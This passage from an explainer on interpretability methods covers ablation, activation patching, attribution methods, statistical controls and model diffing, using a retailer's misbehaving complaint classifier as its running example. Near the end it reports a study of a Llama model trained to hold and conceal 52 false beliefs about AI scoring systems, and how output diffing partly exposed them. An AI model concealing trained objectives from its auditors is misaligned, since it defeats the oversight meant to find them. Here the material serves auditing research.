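To find out which part of the model is responsible, the retailer has to change something inside it, because tests on the text can't show this. One way is to disable an attention head, as in the early BERT experiments, and run the 200 messages again. If the number of mistaken complaint labels falls from 120 to 50, the head contributes to the error. The head may also have other functions, so the retailer should check that the classifier still recognises real complaints.

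If disabling a head changes nothing, the head may still have been involved. Suppose two heads each add 3 points of evidence for a complaint, and the classifier applies that label at 2 points or more. Disabling either head leaves 3 points and the same label, while disabling both removes all the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, calls this compensation the "hydra effect". It is a reason to disable heads in groups as well as one at a time.

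Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, is more precise. It takes three runs:

1. Run the message with "invoice" and save the vector at that word's position in one layer.
2. Run the message with "refund" and record the score for a complaint minus the score for no complaint.
3. Run the "refund" message again, put the saved vector in place of the one at "refund", and let the model finish.

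The two words must have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. If *s* is the difference in scores, the share of the effect that the replacement reproduces is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{refund}}}{s_{\text{invoice}} - s_{\text{refund}}}$$

Suppose *s* is 2 with "refund", −2 with "invoice" and −1 after the replacement. The share is then (−1 − 2)/(−2 − 2), or 0.75. Before the first layer, the replacement is the same as changing the word, so the share is 1. If the share is 0.9 after layer 3 but 0.1 after layer 9, other positions have picked up the information between those layers. A map of the attention at "refund" in layer 9 would then do little to explain the label.

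The patched model is in a state that no real message produced, because one vector comes from a different text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's vectors outside their natural range. The model may then give the expected answer through a computation it never uses on real text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting such routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes had no effect on any test sentence, but an unnatural internal state could activate them. Disabling the routes showed the researchers which interventions had depended on them.

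Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the model's vectors to produce the desired change, gave the worst results. On a task where the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes relied mostly on the planted routes when those routes used individual neurons in unusual ways. On this task, measuring the changed vector's distance from the nearest natural vectors was worse than guessing at identifying the false successes.

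The results for ordinary models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted routes, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent, but the researchers had barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. Their check could miss unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range. So the danger is greatest when someone searches for an intervention that works, and smaller, but not zero, when the replacement is fixed in advance.

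A control at another position helps test a suspicion. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed a model's vectors at the position that seemed to hold its confidence in an answer, and then at the next position. Both changes moved the vectors about equally far from normal, but they affected the stated confidence very differently. The retailer could use the word after "refund" as its control.

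### Controls for the training

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's vectors correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those vectors did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even random weights give different words different vectors, and a classifier can learn from those differences.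 Its success shows that the vectors contain information that did not come from training.

The same arithmetic applies to attention maps. If the retailer tests 144 heads for a change in attention to "refund" and accepts any change with a 5 per cent or lower chance of arising by luck, about seven heads will pass even if nothing has changed. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 144.

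To find out what fine-tuning did, the retailer needs other models to compare:

| Comparison model | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Base model, with only a new classifier trained on top | That the mistake needed changes inside the model. If this version also shows a fall of about 45 points, the classifier on top could have learned the shortcut from the base model's vectors. |
| Copies fine-tuned with other random seeds | That the result is an accident of one run, as it would be if the falls were 45, 8 and 3 points |
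| Copy fine-tuned on shuffled labels | That any fine-tuning on these messages would change attention or neighbours in the same way |
| Copy fine-tuned on data where "refund" is equally common under every label | That the mistake has some cause other than the link between word and label |

The copy trained on shuffled labels is a good control for the maps and neighbour lists but a weak one for the substitution test. It has learned nothing useful about complaints, so it may give nearly every message the same label whichever word is there, and almost any real classifier would show a larger fall. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve equations, had a similar problem because every concept easily exceeded a control made by shuffling its values. The study therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls, and counted a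 result only if it exceeded 95 per cent of the results from those networks. For the retailer's substitution test, the copy trained on balanced data is the stricter comparison.

One control copy isn't enough for a statistical claim. With 20 control copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 per cent. Few retailers will want to fine-tune that many, but even three would show how much the results vary.

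### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Testing every word by substitution takes time, so developers often use an attribution method to choose which words to test. These methods divide the score for a chosen label among the input words, so unlike attention rollout, they can give different results for the labels "refund owed" and "faulty goods".

Integrated gradients compares the text with a baseline, such as a row of blank tokens. It moves from the baseline to the text in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds to each input on the way:

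$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

Here *f* is the score, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline and *a* the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the entries of its embedding. The attributions of all the words add up to the text's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

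Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, one for "refund" and one for "owed", each 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. If both inputs rise together from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score's rate of change with respect to each input equals the current value of the other. That value averages 0.5 along the way, so each word gets 0.5 of the credit. If the baseline already contains "owed", "refund" gets 1 and "owed" gets 0. Both answers are correct for their baselines, but someone who sees only the coloured words can't tell which baseline was used.

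Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. A basic rule divides the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 4 and 2. If they contributed 4 and −3, they receive 24 and −18. The total is still 6, as the method's conservation rule requires, but a small difference between large opposing contributions has produced two huge attributions. Variants of the rule limit this, and they can give different results.

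Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices of this kind and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. An attribution divides a score relative to a baseline, whereas the substitution test measures the effect of changing a word.

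One way to choose a method is to plant a shortcut and see which methods find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this for text classifiers with three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that matters only in a certain context, and a pair of words in a fixed order. The best method varied with the model and the shortcut, and some versions of integrated gradients did very poorly. For BERT, the paper recommends using the length of the gradient at each word. The retailer could plant a nonsense word in one label's training messages, fine-tune a copy, and check whether the chosen method highlights it.

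### When attribution methods and their scores fail

Researchers often rate attribution methods by removing or keeping the words that a method ranks highly and measuring how the output changes. In 2026, Huang and Chan found that one such score, Soft-NS, gives better scores to methods that assign high attributions to everything. Soft-NS keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's attribution and otherwise sets it to zero. High attributions therefore keep more of the text, and the score improves as the output gets closer to the original.

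They tested this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Source of the attributions | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |

By this measure, random numbers scored better than any of the three real methods. Huang and Chan correct the fault by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.40 to 0.27 without changing their order.

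After the correction, random attributions came last on average in both models tested when the score rewarded keeping the right words, but they still beat at least two real methods in each model when it rewarded removing the right words. The real methods had an advantage only when the test kept or removed more than about half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context.

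A second test used texts where the researchers knew which words should matter. For *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence giving a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for it. They applied seven attribution methods and measured what share of the total attribution fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. Even in the shortest texts, more than half fell on irrelevant words. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same value. The misplaced attributions tended to fall on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

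One of the seven was AT2, which had done well at estimating the influence of whole passages. The failure is serious for anyone who relies on the total attribution of a long text, but the measure also exaggerates it. Suppose 80 relevant tokens each receive ten times as much attribution as any irrelevant token. Together they receive 66 per cent of the total in a text of 500 tokens but 17 per cent in a text of 4,000, although the ranking is perfect in both. The test also assumes that irrelevant words have no influence, but a model may depend on a full stop that serves as an attention sink.

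The same study found that attention scores can affect answers directly. The researchers hid three sentences with conflicting passwords, and the model answered with the first. When they raised the attention scores of the second sentence, the probability of its password rose from about 14 to 40 per cent, and the model's answer changed.

### Full stops in a benchmark study

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models did well on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about common misconceptions, partly because its questions had influenced the models' development. They wrote a new set meant to be indistinguishable from part of the old one. If a model scored clearly lower on the new set, its original score was probably inflated.

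To check that the two sets of questions matched, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to tell them apart. As long as it could, the new questions still needed work. The researchers used integrated gradients to find which words let BERT identify the new questions, but the highest attributions often went to the full stops at the end of sentences, which didn't show what to rewrite.

The researchers then counted single words and pairs of adjacent words in the two sets. They recorded both total occurrences and the number of entries containing each word or pair, because the answer options within an entry often repeat each other. For example, "tomato juice" appears in two options of a question about removing the smell of a skunk, which makes two occurrences but only one entry. After the revisions, BERT's accuracy was 53.7 per cent, statistically no better than guessing. Some of the twenty models tested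 scored up to 16 percentage points lower on the new questions.

The attribution to the full stops may have been correct. Answer options tend to end with a full stop, so BERT could have used the full stops to count the options. Haimes and colleagues advise matching the number of options because this is likely to help the sets pass the test. Alternatively, the full-stop positions may have collected information from the words before them, as some attention sinks do. Removing the last full stop from every option, and separately adding an option to some questions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

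The researchers could act on the results of counting, but counting, like exact lookup, describes only the texts. The retailer still needs the substitution test to show that the classifier has learned a shortcut.

### Comparing the two models directly

All these tests start with a suspicion about a particular word. Model diffing, which directly compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for.

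Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

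They translated this average into the tokens it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's vectors while the model was writing. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and with the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about cakes, although none of the web texts was related to baking.

An AI agent then tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With these results and five chances to question the models, it found the general subject for 91 per cent of them. Without the results, it found the subject for only 39 per cent, even with 50 chances. To check that the difference mattered, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the base model's. The fine-tuned model's predictions of its own training texts worsened more than when the researchers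 used directions taken from the differences between random tokens.

The traces were strong because the training data was uniform. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for roughly the right subject. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. For the retailer, the method might reveal only that the model was trained on complaints. A more useful version would average the differences at "refund" in customers' messages and compare them with those at "weekend".

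In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' outputs instead. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score. They record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then list the tokens recorded most often. Like the spurious score, this method covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to choose a word first. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of training data tested.

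In a harder test, other researchers had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then to hide them. The list pointed to about a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that the scoring systems like recipes with chocolate. But the researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched them to tokens. Someone who saw only "math" or "population" in the list would have had trouble guessing the corresponding belief. The results also depended on the choice of texts, as a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual texts. The method also needs next-token scores, which a classifier with four labels doesn't produce.

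Model diffing can itself mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined crosscoders, which describe two models' activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has a direction in each model, and if its direction in the base model has zero length, the feature appears to be new.

In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be new were suspect. The usual training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak base-model direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. It can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. A different training method, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length, largely avoided both problems.

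It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning or from the texts used to look for it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to train the feature-finding tool in stages, changing the texts and the model separately. The retailer can apply the same idea with less work by running each model on both general text and customers' messages.

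These methods search more widely than inspection by eye and produce numbers that other people can check, but their results are still suspicions. If the average difference at "refund" resembles the one for angry phrases, the retailer can remove that difference from the fine-tuned model and see whether the number of mistaken complaint labels falls below 120.

### A short protocol

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. The important thing is to keep exploring and testing apart:

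1. Inspect attention maps, neighbours, attributions and model differences on one set of messages. Keep a record of how many words, heads and layers were examined, since a striking result is more likely to be luck if it was the best of hundreds.
2. State a hypothesis and a result that would count against it. For example, replacing "refund" in harmless messages will lower the share called complaints by at least 20 points more than replacing a control word will. A smaller difference means the hypothesis has failed.
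3. Fix the test set before looking further. It should contain new messages, with the replacement words, near misses, control models and random seeds already chosen.
4. Intervene on the text first, because the result is easier to interpret. Disable heads or replace activations only if it matters where in the model the mistake arises, and repeat the intervention at a control position.
5. Report every test, including the words that made no difference, the seeds where the effect disappeared and the attributions that nobody could explain. If "refund" was the only one of 40 suspected words to pass, readers need to know about the other 39.
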